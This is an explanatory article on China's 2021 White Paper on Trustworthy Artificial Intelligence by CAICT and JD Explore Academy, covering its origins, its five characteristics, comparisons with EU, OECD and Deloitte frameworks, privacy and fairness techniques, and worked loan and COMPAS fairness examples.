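# The 2021 White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence by CAICT and JD Explore Academy

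## Who wrote the white paper, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (可信人工智能白皮书, 2021) is a Chinese report on how to build AI systems that people have good reason to trust. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), wrote it with JD Explore Academy, a research unit of the e-commerce company JD. They use "trustworthy AI" to mean both AI whose security, reliability, explainability and accountability justify trust and the methods for building it. They name five characteristics that such AI should have, then discuss the technology, company practices and testing that might produce them.

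CAICT published the white paper on its website on 9 July 2021, during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a trade and policy event held in Shanghai from 8 to 10 July. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English translation on 25 August, and CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2023) confirms both dates. WAIC's organisers counted 324 exhibitors and 1,261 speakers. In their own report, they put the white paper first among the publications released at the conference and called it the country's first on the subject. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, made the narrower claim in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) that it was China's first "high-profile" white paper on trustworthy AI.

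The *China Daily* reporter He Wei (2021), in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for*, writes that CAICT released the document during the conference, and quotes Tao Dacheng, the director of JD Explore Academy. Neither this article nor the organisers' report names the forum that hosted the launch or the people who drafted the white paper, so both remain unknown. Tao told He Wei that reliable AI is marked by stability, explainability, privacy protection and fairness. The white paper's technical chapter covers the same four subjects, so JD's researchers may well have written it, though nobody has confirmed this.

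### A think tank inside the state

CAICT, founded in 1957, is directly under MIIT. In a profile carried by the mobile industry association GSA, it calls itself a specialised think tank "for the government", although in English the term suggests an institute that observes government from outside. It also does work that think tanks elsewhere do not. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile by a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes CAICT as central to certifying equipment for China's 5G trials. Its experts have contributed to legislation, including the Cybersecurity Law, and sit on working groups of the national committee for information security standards.

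CAICT often publishes white papers, on subjects from blockchain to big data. DigiChina sees them partly as bureaucratic politics, since they help MIIT compete with other centres of power in the Chinese party-state to set technical standards. MacroPolo's Sheehan writes that CAICT often represents the ministry's position. A reader in 2021 could therefore reasonably take the white paper as a sign of how MIIT officials were thinking about AI, but not as a decision they had made.

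CAICT also has regular contact with the companies it writes about through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a government-sponsored industry body founded in October 2017. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, describe its founders as a group of institutions led by MIIT, two other ministries and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They found that 511 of the alliance's 567 named members were companies as of March 2020, but that state-owned enterprises and government bodies made up nearly half of the vice-chairs. They conclude that the alliance probably follows the central government's priorities where these differ from industry's.

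CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat, according to *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024), a report by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. AIIA had 1,102 members by November 2024. SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) shows that the ties have lasted, listing a serving MIIT official and CAICT's president among the attendees at the February meeting.

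CAICT also had a stake in the subject. In April 2021, three months before the white paper came out, it opened a "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme and invited Chinese companies to submit products for testing, MacroPolo reports. The white paper then recommended testing, a service CAICT itself had begun to provide, as one of the main ways to make AI trustworthy. That doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and Sheehan thought it among the most promising in the document.

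### Why a retailer took part

JD is best known for selling goods online, but by 2021 it also wanted to sell technology to other businesses. *In-Depth Report* (Yang, 2021), an article on JD's corporate blog, puts the company's 2020 technology spending at nearly 18 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) and its research and development staff at more than 18,000. On 31 March 2021 JD merged its digital-services arm, JD Digits, with its cloud and AI businesses to offer technology services to business partners. One product was an AI system that inspects goods on factory production lines. Manufacturers that use a supplier's software for quality control need some assurance that it works, and a supplier that can give this assurance has an additional selling point.

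JD's executives had made the connection themselves. Bowen Zhou, who chaired the company's technology committee, told Yang that trustworthiness is "how AI can continue to expand and grow". Zhou (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, had already listed six dimensions of the idea:

- fairness
- accountability
- value alignment
- robustness, which the white paper calls stability (chiefly the ability to withstand attacks and interference)
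- reproducibility
- explainability

Zhou regarded fairness, accountability and value alignment as matters of social responsibility, and the other three as technical problems that JD's researchers ought to work on.

CAICT and JD Explore Academy include this work in their timeline of trustworthy AI. The JD entries start in 2019, when Zhou presented the six dimensions at Wuzhen, the town that hosts China's World Internet Conference, and run to April 2021, when the Academy took up trustworthy AI as a research direction. Zhou most likely gave much the same talk at Wuzhen twice. Sina Technology's *京东周伯文谈AI挑战* (2020) reports a speech by Zhou there on the same six dimensions in November 2020, but the list existed well before then. Zhou's own essay dates from January 2020, and Yang also places the list's origin in 2019.

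China Banking News reports that JD announced the Academy on 25 November 2020, at a company conference in Beijing, with ethics among its research areas and a plan to recruit leading scientists worldwide. Tao, a machine-learning researcher with more than 500 papers, became its first head. 图与推荐's lecture notice *京东探索研究院院长陶大程:深度学习的基础与可信AI* (2021), from two months after the white paper, lists trustworthy AI as his main research field. A joint publication with a ministry's think tank was an obvious early project for a new institute with that director.

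The white paper's five characteristics differ from JD's own list, though. They include privacy, which is missing from Zhou's six dimensions, and leave out two that Zhou includes, value alignment and reproducibility.

### Five risks

CAICT and JD Explore Academy start from the claim that AI's risks had caused a crisis of trust. They name five risks, which He Wei also lists: insecure algorithms, opaque models, biased decisions caused by biased data, unclear liability, and leaks of private information through misused data. Well-known incidents from the years before 2021 illustrate these risks.

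Insecurity here covers both accidents and attacks. Most modern AI uses deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from a very large number of examples. Such a program can fail when an input is unlike those examples, and an attacker can design an input to make it fail. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The car's software had not recognised her as a pedestrian.

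Opacity is a different complaint, since people may get no explanation for a model's decisions about them even when the model is accurate. A school district in Houston, Texas, rated its teachers partly on scores from a proprietary algorithm. Teachers could not check how their scores were calculated, and some of them and their union sued. In 2017 the district agreed to stop dismissing teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

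A model becomes biased when it learns from training examples that reflect a past injustice. The standard example is COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics accuse it of treating Black defendants unfairly.

Liability is hard to assign after a failure because an automated decision may depend on the owner, the developer, the maker of the machine and whoever was supposed to be watching it. A court cannot punish a program, so it has to choose among them. After the death in Arizona, for example, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 prosecutors charged the safety driver behind the wheel.

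ZAO, an app that let users put their faces into film clips, was a recent Chinese example of data misuse. It became hugely popular in 2019, but then people noticed how much its user agreement let the company do with their pictures. MIIT, the ministry that oversees CAICT, called in the app's owner and told it to fix how it handled data.

Incidents like these are good evidence that AI systems in use had harmed people or put them at risk, but weaker evidence for a *crisis of trust*, which is a claim about public opinion and would need surveys to back it. China's AI industry certainly had enough customers. By CAICT's own figures, which He Wei quotes, it reached 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15 percent in a year. The phrase is probably better read as a warning about where growth might stall.

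The choice of risks also shapes the rest of the white paper, as each of the five corresponds to one of the five characteristics of trustworthy AI. For example, insecure algorithms call for AI that is reliable and controllable, and opaque models call for AI that is transparent and explainable. All five are failures that a developer or operator could do something about. The list does not include state surveillance, which foreign critics of Chinese AI often raise.

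### Principles without a method

By 2021 there were already many statements of AI principles. In the preface, CAICT and JD Explore Academy quote Xi Jinping, who told the Politburo in October 2018 that AI must be secure, reliable and controllable. They also cite the AI principles that the G20 group of large economies put forward in June 2019. China had published its own eight governance principles in 2019, including fairness, respect for privacy and shared responsibility, and AIIA had drafted a "Joint Pledge" for its members. New America published its *Translation* of that draft with a comment that the contents were "relatively general", a description that fits AI principles as a whole. Some law also existed, including the Cybersecurity Law, which CAICT's experts had worked on.

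According to the white paper, companies lacked a systematic method for putting AI principles into practice. For example, a bank that has promised to use AI fairly might want a model to decide on loans. The promise does not settle whether its engineers should compare approval rates between men and women, or error rates, or the treatment of two applicants with similar finances. It also leaves open how large a gap is too large, and who may stop the launch if the model fails. Without answers to such questions, the bank can publish its principles, change nothing in how it builds the model, and still claim to have an ethics policy. The white paper warns of this danger when it says that ethics could become mere show. Its preface proposes translating "abstract AI principles into concrete practices", which the white paper calls an urgent task for industry.

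Tao was more specific in Shanghai, telling He Wei that the "first and foremost task" is to find ways to quantify the stability, explainability, privacy and fairness of algorithms, models and systems. Engineers can improve what they can measure, and outside testers can check it. But putting a number on a quality like fairness does not settle whether it can be measured in a way everyone accepts.

People at the conference described the gap differently. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who headed the national expert committee on AI governance, told He Wei that proven rules for regulating the market were lacking, and that China would have to write the rules while developing the technology. The White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence also calls for more legislation, but most of it is about what companies and industry bodies could do in the meantime.

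The white paper has five chapters. The first covers the five risks, the response of governments and companies around the world, and the need for a method. The second lays out the framework and its five characteristics, and the third surveys the technologies that support it. The fourth describes what companies should do at each stage of building and running an AI system, and what the industry should organise jointly. The fifth makes recommendations to government, researchers, companies and industry bodies.

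### Advice or regulation?

Two widely used databases classify the white paper differently. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that catalogues national AI policies, marks its entry *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025) as "non-binding" and files it under key reports and white papers. Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation, lists the paper in *Published White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* as a "design requirement" that the executive branch of China's central government "adopted" on 9 July 2021.

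The OECD's label fits the text. A design requirement is an enforceable rule about what a product must do, whereas CAICT and JD Explore Academy offer "suggestions for the future development of trustworthy AI" and end their preface by inviting readers to correct their mistakes. One of their main recommendations is that China should draft more legislation on trustworthy AI, which suggests they did not see the white paper as legislation. Digital Policy Alert's own description of the document is more accurate than its label, since it calls CAICT a think tank and the contents "background and guidance". The most likely explanation is that the database sorts everything it records, including think-tank reports, into categories made for laws and regulations.

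The OECD's entry is also flawed because it names MIIT as the responsible organisation. MIIT is CAICT's parent, but the white paper credits CAICT and JD Explore Academy, and the latter belongs to a private company. CSET has the plainest classification, a research report by a think tank. A Chinese company broke no rule by ignoring the white paper in 2021, but it had some reason to read it, because the people who wrote it also tested AI products, ran the industry alliance's secretariat and helped draft laws.

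## What does the white paper mean by "trustworthy", and how much did it take from abroad?

CAICT and JD Explore Academy define trustworthy AI to include both the qualities that justify trust and the methods for producing them. They aim to put ethical requirements into engineering practice without holding back innovation. A requirement suits this aim best if an engineer or manager can act on it, as with "encrypt the patients' records". A requirement like "respect human dignity" needs much interpretation first.

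A year earlier, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had published a stricter definition. Their *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". They define trust separately, as a user's confidence that a product will behave as intended. People can trust a bad product because of its advertising, or fail to trust a good one. CAICT and JD Explore Academy start from a crisis of trust, but most of their proposals would make AI more trustworthy, on the assumption that trust will follow.

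Some critics reject the term because they think AI cannot meet the conditions for being trusted. 何 (2023), in *人工智能可以作为置信对象吗?*, replies that these critics and their opponents rely too much on a model of trust between people, and should instead examine the properties that make a system worthy of trust. The white paper's five characteristics are such properties.

### The five characteristics

A program that looks for tumours in hospital scans can illustrate all five.

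To be *reliable and controllable*, the program has to give consistent results in ordinary use and keep working when a scan is blurred or someone has tampered with it. Doctors also have to be able to supervise the program and take over from it. English-language sources usually split the technical requirements into reliability, which is consistent behaviour, and robustness, which the white paper calls "stability".

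*Transparent and explainable* means that the hospital should tell patients that AI is involved and what it is for, and that a doctor should be able to find out why the program flagged a particular scan. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI*, point out that a system can be transparent without being interpretable. The hospital could publish everything about the program's training data and still not know why the program flagged a particular patient.

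*Data protection* corresponds to privacy. The hospital must collect and store scans lawfully, and the program must not leak them. Leaks are a risk because a trained model can reveal details of its training data.

*Clear responsibilities* corresponds to accountability. The manufacturer, the hospital and the doctor should know in advance who is responsible for a missed tumour, and the system should keep records that let an investigator trace what went wrong. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a presentation by CAICT's Wang Yuntao (2023), also includes a compensation mechanism in the framework.

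*Diversity and tolerance* is the least obvious name, because it mostly means fairness. The program should work as well for women as for men, which requires training data that includes enough of both. Other translators write "inclusiveness" instead of "tolerance", which here doesn't refer to tolerating errors.

The five therefore cover all six labels common in English: reliability, robustness, explainability, privacy, fairness and accountability. They also include human control, which is not among the six. Reproducibility, which was on JD's earlier list, has no heading of its own, but Wang's diagram of the framework includes a test for it.

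In their preface, however, CAICT and JD Explore Academy name only stability, explainability and fairness as the "core issues", without saying why. The omission of responsibility is easy to explain, since responsibility depends on laws and contracts and nobody can find it by examining an algorithm. The omission of privacy is harder to explain, because Tao Dacheng, the head of JD's institute, listed it beside the other three as something to quantify. Perhaps they thought privacy already had workable technical answers. Long and colleagues cite a CAICT count from April 2022 in which privacy protection made up 63 percent of the patents, explainability 10 percent and fairness 6 percent. These shares fit that explanation but do not prove it, because companies also patent heavily in areas that still worry them.

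### Eighty-four documents

CAICT and JD Explore Academy support their choice of five with a survey of AI ethics guidelines by three researchers at ETH Zurich. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations, and tagged the ethical content of each by hand. They then grouped the tags into eleven principles and counted how many documents mentioned each one. Five appeared in more than half:

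| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Characteristic in the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Transparent and explainable |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Diversity and tolerance |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Reliable and controllable |
| Responsibility | 60 | Clear responsibilities |
| Privacy | 47 | Data protection |

Beneficence, or doing good, appeared in 41 documents, just under half. Freedom and autonomy appeared in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. Two thirds of the documents did not mention trust, the central idea of the white paper.

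How often a principle appears is a sensible guide if the aim is a framework that foreign customers and regulators will recognise, but it is a poor measure of importance. Every document in the count has equal weight, so the joint statement of the G7 leaders counts as much as a blog post by Unity Technologies, which makes software for video games. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, is counted three times because it issued three reports. Companies were the largest group of issuers, with 19 documents, and a company writing its own rules has little reason to emphasise solidarity with the workers its products might replace.

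The sample is also an odd basis for a Chinese framework. Jobin and colleagues included documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and their table lists no issuer from China. The United States and the United Kingdom together supplied more than a third of the documents. The researchers ended their search on 23 April 2019, before the G20 countries or China's national expert committee had published their principles.

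The totals also depend on how the tags were grouped. "Justice and fairness" includes equality, accessibility, diversity and the right to challenge a decision, and a broad category turns up in more documents than a narrow one. Jobin and colleagues found that no principle appeared in all 84 documents, and that documents using the same word often differed on what it meant, why it mattered and who should act on it.

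They also wanted more attention paid to principles that scored low, including dignity and solidarity, and called the neglect of sustainability "particularly problematic" given how much energy AI uses. CAICT and JD Explore Academy instead took only the five most popular principles.

### The list is older than the count

The survey cannot be where the five came from, because a Chinese list with nearly the same items already existed. On 31 May 2019 AIIA, the industry alliance whose secretariat CAICT runs, released its draft "Joint Pledge". The preprint by Jobin and colleagues came out in June. In New America's translation, the draft's chapter of principles has five articles:

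- secure/safe and controllable
- transparent and explainable
- protect privacy
- clarify responsibilities
- diversity and inclusivity

Long and colleagues give the same five headings for the final pledge of August 2019. By 2021 "secure" had become "reliable" and "protect privacy" had become "data protection", but the list had otherwise hardly changed. Wang's account, that CAICT analysed documents from around the world and saw them converge on five elements, better describes how the list was checked than where it came from.

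The pledge also had a chapter of general provisions, under which AI developers were to uphold human freedom and dignity, enhance well-being, be fair and avoid harm. The white paper's five characteristics include fairness and harm prevention, but not freedom, dignity or well-being. China's national expert committee had also made common well-being the goal of AI development in its eight principles of June 2019, *新一代人工智能治理原则*, which also mention ecological sustainability. CAICT and JD Explore Academy therefore had Chinese models for a broader list but chose a narrower one.

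Long and colleagues trace the Chinese idea of trustworthy AI back to November 2017, when the computer scientist He Jifeng proposed it at a Xiangshan Science Conference, one of a series of meetings for senior Chinese scientists. They summarise his version as having three elements, human, information and physical, which divide up a system and have little in common with a list of ethical principles. He Jifeng is known for mathematical methods of proving that software does what its designers intended, so his proposal probably owes more to software engineering than to ethics. The white paper combines that engineering outlook with the pledge's five headings. In 2020, between the pledge and the white paper, AIIA issued operating guidelines meant to help companies apply the principles.

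"Controllable" is the clearest sign of a domestic source. Jobin and colleagues have no such category, and their tags for non-maleficence include security and safety but not control. Xi Jinping called for control in his 2018 remarks to the Politburo, and New America noted in 2019 that "secure/safe and controllable" was already a stock phrase of Chinese digital policy.

The other four headings may well have come from abroad, though earlier than the white paper's account suggests. The European Commission's expert group published a draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019, less than eight weeks before AIIA's draft. Both lists put discrimination under a heading that starts with "diversity". This looks like borrowing, though it could be a coincidence, and no published drafting history settles the question.

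### The foreign sources

CAICT and JD Explore Academy openly discuss their interest in foreign work in part of their first chapter. The G20 principles cited in the preface are a version of the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which OECD members adopted in May of that year, a month before the G20 followed. China belongs to the G20 but not the OECD, and according to a later OECD report, it was not among the eight non-members that had signed up to the Recommendation by December 2023. China could support much the same principles through the G20 without joining the OECD's agreement.

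The White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence draws on two documents from the European Union. The European Commission's white paper of February 2020 proposed legal requirements for high-risk uses of AI. The draft AI law of April 2021 turned that proposal into legal provisions and also proposed banning some uses outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. The Chinese paper also draws on two sources from the United States: an executive order of December 2020, which set principles for federal agencies that use AI, and work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how to assess trustworthiness.

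Two more sources are closer to the white paper's practical aims. ISO and IEC have a working group on trustworthiness within SC 42, their joint subcommittee on AI. Germany's federal cybersecurity office had drawn up criteria for auditing AI services sold through the cloud. Such criteria are more useful to an auditor than a statement of principles because they specify the evidence a supplier has to produce.

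China was also doing this kind of work at home. According to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group*, the Chinese group was set up on 6 August 2020 within a national AI subcommittee that is also numbered SC 42. The group's job is to study the elements of trustworthiness and how to test them. Chinese engineers who followed the international standards would have known the foreign vocabulary well before July 2021.

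### How close is the match?

The table sets the five characteristics beside the seven requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) and the OECD's five principles.

| White paper | EU expert group | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | Technical robustness and safety; human agency and oversight | Robustness, security and safety |
| Transparent and explainable | Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
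| Data protection | Privacy and data governance | No separate heading; part of human-centred values |
| Clear responsibilities | Accountability | Accountability |
| Diversity and tolerance | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Human-centred values and fairness |
| No counterpart | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |

The white paper has nothing to match the last row, so a model could have all five characteristics and still use enormous amounts of electricity or put thousands of people out of work. The white paper does provide for human takeover, but it treats this as part of controllability, a safeguard against a system that goes wrong, and an emergency stop button would satisfy much of that requirement. The EU group makes human agency a requirement of its own, under which AI should help people make informed decisions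 and support their fundamental rights, and a stop button would satisfy only a small part of it.

Matt Sheehan, writing for MacroPolo, claimed that the white paper's framework "maps almost exactly" onto one by the consulting firm Deloitte and aligns closely with the OECD's. The first half holds up. Deloitte lists six dimensions:

- transparency and explainability
- fairness and impartiality
- robustness and reliability
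- safety and security
- responsibility and accountability
- respect for privacy

The lists agree except on human control if the two technical items in the middle are merged. But Deloitte cannot be the source, because AIwire (2020) carried the firm's launch announcement in August 2020, a year after AIIA's final pledge. Both lists probably drew on the same international discussion and suited organisations that wanted to help companies manage AI.

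The white paper matches the OECD's principles less closely. Three of the OECD's five principles have a direct counterpart in the white paper and a fourth has a partial one, since the white paper includes fairness but not the "human-centred values" that share the heading. The details differ more than the headings. According to Digital Watch's *OECD Council adopts AI recommendations*, the OECD wants AI systems designed in line with the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and wants people to be able to challenge the outcomes. The names of the white paper's five characteristics don't imply any of these requirements.

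The five characteristics describe how a system should work, but give little guidance on which systems nobody should build. Suppose a police force runs a network of face-recognition cameras that is hard to fool, can explain its matches, keeps its data secure, logs every search under an officer's name and is equally accurate for every ethnic group. The network would do well on all five, and the police could still use it to track people who had done nothing except attend a protest. The EU's draft law did address which uses to prohibit or restrict, with its bans and with limits on live face recognition by police in public places.

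Similar headings also don't show that enforcement was similar, although the contrast with Europe was smaller in 2021 than it may seem. The EU group's seven requirements were voluntary, like the white paper's five, and the EU's AI Act was still a draft. When the EU passed the Act, it mentioned the seven in the preamble as "non-binding" principles and put the binding duties in the articles.

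## What does the framework ask companies and the industry to do?

The framework diagram has layers for the five characteristics, the supporting technologies, what companies should do, and what the industry should organise jointly. Wang's 2023 version splits company practice into planning and design, development and testing, and operation, with tasks for each characteristic. This makes some gaps easy to spot, such as when a company has a fairness policy but nobody checks fairness after launch.

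### Four technologies

The technology layer covers stability, explainability, privacy and fairness.

Stability mostly means resisting attacks. In a poisoning attack, someone adds bad examples to the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. A backdoor attack plants a hidden trigger in the model, which behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, such as a sticker in the corner of an image. An adversarial attack changes the input rather than the model. Wang's slides mention a reported test in which RealAI, a Chinese AI security company, unlocked 19 phones with glasses designed to fool face recognition.

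The main defence against adversarial attacks is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Write θ for the model's internal settings, x for an input, y for the correct answer, δ for the attacker's change to the input and L for the size of the model's error. The engineers then try to solve:

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

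The maximum inside the brackets is the worst damage an attacker can do with changes no larger than r. The minimum outside selects the model for which that damage is smallest. In practice, engineers can only approximate the worst attack, and the model may still fail against a change larger than r.

Eight JD researchers, including Bowen Zhou, published a much fuller review of these methods in October 2021. *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices* (Li et al., 2021) reports that conventional adversarial training protects a model against the attack used in training but leaves it vulnerable to others. Researchers improved the defence, but new attacks then defeated the improved version.

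Some models, such as short decision trees, are easy to explain because a person can follow them from top to bottom. Deep learning models can't be read that way, so engineers try to explain their decisions afterwards. A well-known method, LIME, approximates the model near a single decision. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output f(z) for each copy z, and looks for a simple formula g that minimises the sum of w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², where the weight w(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. For a refused loan, g might show that two missed payments lowered the score far more than a modest income did. The formula holds only for inputs close to that applicant's, and Li, Zhou and colleagues warn that such explanations can change with small disturbances and are hard to verify.

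Where a model is hard to explain, CAICT and JD Explore Academy ask instead for records that would let someone repeat its training and get the same result. These records help an investigator find out which data and code produced a faulty model, but they are little use to an applicant who wants to know why a bank rejected them.

For privacy, CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommend differential privacy and federated learning. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what an algorithm outputs. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs S:

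Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Engineers usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise. When the privacy parameter ε is 0.1, including a person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11 percent, so the output reveals very little about that person. When ε is 5, the probability can rise by a factor of up to about 148, which offers very little protection. A company can truthfully advertise differential privacy in both cases.

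Federated learning works in a cycle:

1. A central server sends the current model to many phones, or to several hospitals or banks.
2. Each of them trains the model on its own data.
3. Each sends back the changes to the model and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the changes into a new model and starts again.

The white paper warns that this process can leak data. For example, a phone might train a basic linear model on one customer's record. It then sends a change for each input, equal to the model's error multiplied by that input, and a change for the model's constant term, equal to the error alone (both scaled by the same step size). Anyone who sees the update can divide each input's change by the constant term's change and recover the record exactly. Larger models and bigger batches of data make this harder, though not always impossible. Keeping raw data on the device therefore gives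 only partial protection, so engineers often add noise or encryption.

Group fairness measures compare a model's results between groups, such as men and women, while individual measures check whether it treats similar people alike. Engineers can correct an unfair model by rebalancing the data before training, penalising the model for gaps between groups during training, or adjusting its outputs afterwards. Adjusting the outputs often takes the fewest resources because the model doesn't have to be retrained.

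### A loan model from design to shutdown

Take again the bank that has promised to use AI fairly, and suppose it wants a model to approve or refuse small online loans. The bank and its figures are invented. Before anyone writes code, the framework calls for a list of design requirements, which might look like this:

| Characteristic | The bank's requirement |
|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | A loan officer can overrule any decision, and one switch returns all applications to staff |
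| Transparent and explainable | Applicants learn that a model assesses them, and get the main reasons for a refusal |
| Data protection | Lawyers review which data the bank may collect, and engineers assess how it could leak |
| Clear responsibilities | A named manager answers for the model, and the system logs every decision |
| Diversity and tolerance | The training data includes enough men and women, and the bank compares their results |

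During development, engineers record where the data came from, which version of the code they ran and what settings they used. They also attack the model, for example by disguising transfers between an applicant's own accounts as a salary.

Then they test it on 2,000 past loans, half to men and half to women. Of these borrowers, 800 men and 700 women repaid. The model would have approved 700 of the men, including 640 who repaid, and 550 of the women, including 490 who repaid. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe three principles of group fairness, and the bank's results differ under each:

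| What the bank compares | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants approved (independence) | 70% | 55% |
| Share of good borrowers approved (separation) | 80% | 70% |
| Share of approved borrowers who repaid (sufficiency) | 91% | 89% |

An engineer who looks only at the last row will see hardly any problem, but a rejected woman will probably care more about the second row. The bank could close the gap in the first row by accepting lower scores from women until it approves 150 more of them. If half of those 150 would repay, the gap in the second row also almost disappears, but the share of approved women who repay falls to 81 percent, against 91 percent for men. The bank would also refuse some men whose scores are as good as those of women it accepts, which may be unfair by a measure of individual fairness. The white paper provides the measures and correction methods but leaves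 the choice to the bank.

The test also makes lending look fairer than it is, because the bank knows about repayment only for people it lent to. If it wrongly turned women away in the past, those women are missing from the data.

After launch, staff monitor the model. Suppose its approval rate drops from 63 percent to 45 percent in a week because a payroll company has changed how it labels salary payments and the model no longer counts them as income. The manager switches the model off, and loan officers take over, using the bank's older rules. Staff use the log to find the applicants the model refused that week and the data used in each decision. The bank reassesses those applicants and compensates any who had to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

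Much of this depends on decisions at the design stage, since a bank can't take over from a model if the bank has already dismissed its loan officers. The white paper does not specify how large a drop should trigger a shutdown, how fast staff must respond or how much compensation is due.

### Managers, testers and insurers

CAICT and JD Explore Academy also want companies to have a team responsible for trustworthy AI, led by the head of the company, as well as staff training and regular audits. Putting the head in charge is sensible because a chief executive can delay a profitable launch, which a fairness engineer can rarely do. But the chief executive is also responsible for profits, and internal auditors work for the same person. Li, Zhou and colleagues say internal audits can examine everything without exposing trade secrets, but think independent audits do more to win public trust.

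At industry level the white paper proposes standards, third-party evaluation and insurance. Standards come first because two testers can only compare results if they test the same thing in the same way. The framework then lists six subjects for testing:

- security
- robustness
- reproducibility
- data protection, through a review of how the company collects, uses and stores data
- traceability
- fairness

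These subjects require different kinds of assessment. A tester can attack the loan model and count how often the attack succeeds. The data protection review is closer to a legal inspection. A traceability test checks whether someone can reconstruct a decision from the logs, so a bank could pass it even if many of its decisions were bad.

Commercial insurance would pay people harmed by an AI system even if the developer could not. Insurers could also encourage caution by charging less for systems that had passed independent tests. The usual objection is moral hazard, meaning that a company takes more risks once somebody else pays for the damage. A blog post by LawAI, a legal research institute, accepts this danger but argues that insurers can often still reduce harm where policyholders had too little reason to be careful before they were insured. Many AI developers have too little reason,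 since people harmed by a model may never learn that a model was involved. In 2021, though, insurers had few past claims on which to base prices.

### When requirements conflict

The white paper says that its requirements can conflict, but gives no rule for deciding between them. Li, Zhou and colleagues write that a detailed explanation can reveal private data or help an attacker, and that training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate overall and less fair to some groups. A company that improves each quality separately may end up with a worse system.

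Sometimes even two measures of the same quality conflict. The best-known case is COMPAS, an American program for predicting reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias. ProPublica's analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had given low scores to 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants.

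The program looks much better on another measure. Of the defendants it rated as higher risk, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white ones reoffended, so a high rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) explains that a program can have both this property, called calibration, and equal error rates only in special cases, such as when both groups reoffend at the same rate. In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white ones reoffended.

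A hypothetical tool shows why the rates matter. Suppose it flags 65 percent of reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend. Among 1,000 Black defendants, 514 reoffend and the tool flags 334 of them. It must then also flag about 223 people who do not reoffend, or 46 percent of all the Black defendants who do not reoffend. The same calculation for 1,000 white defendants gives 171 false alarms, or 28 percent. A Black defendant who does not reoffend is therefore far more likely to be flagged than a white defendant who does not, even though the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its warnings are equally reliable.

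According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's reporters built their dataset in a way that inflated the overall reoffending rate to 45 percent, when it should have been 36 percent. The 63 and 59 percent figures are therefore probably too high, but the mistake had little effect on the error rates behind the accusation.

There is also a partial solution. COMPAS produces both a numerical score and a risk category, and *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that the scores can be calibrated while the categories have equal error rates. A court that wanted this would first have to decide that equal error rates matter for the categories. The loan example involves the same kind of decision, which an engineer cannot make by measuring more carefully.

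CAICT and JD Explore Academy write that courts in Chicago used COMPAS, which is probably a mistake. Timothy Evans, then chief judge of the circuit court for Cook County, which includes Chicago, writes in *Statement from Chief Judge Timothy C. Evans* that the county's central bond court began using a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, for felony cases in July 2015, and that its suburban courthouses later adopted it too. His statement covers only decisions about release before trial, so courts may have used COMPAS at another stage. The well-known evidence of bias in COMPAS comes from Florida, and a mistake about Chicago would not affect the white paper's point about biased data.

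### How much of this could anyone measure?

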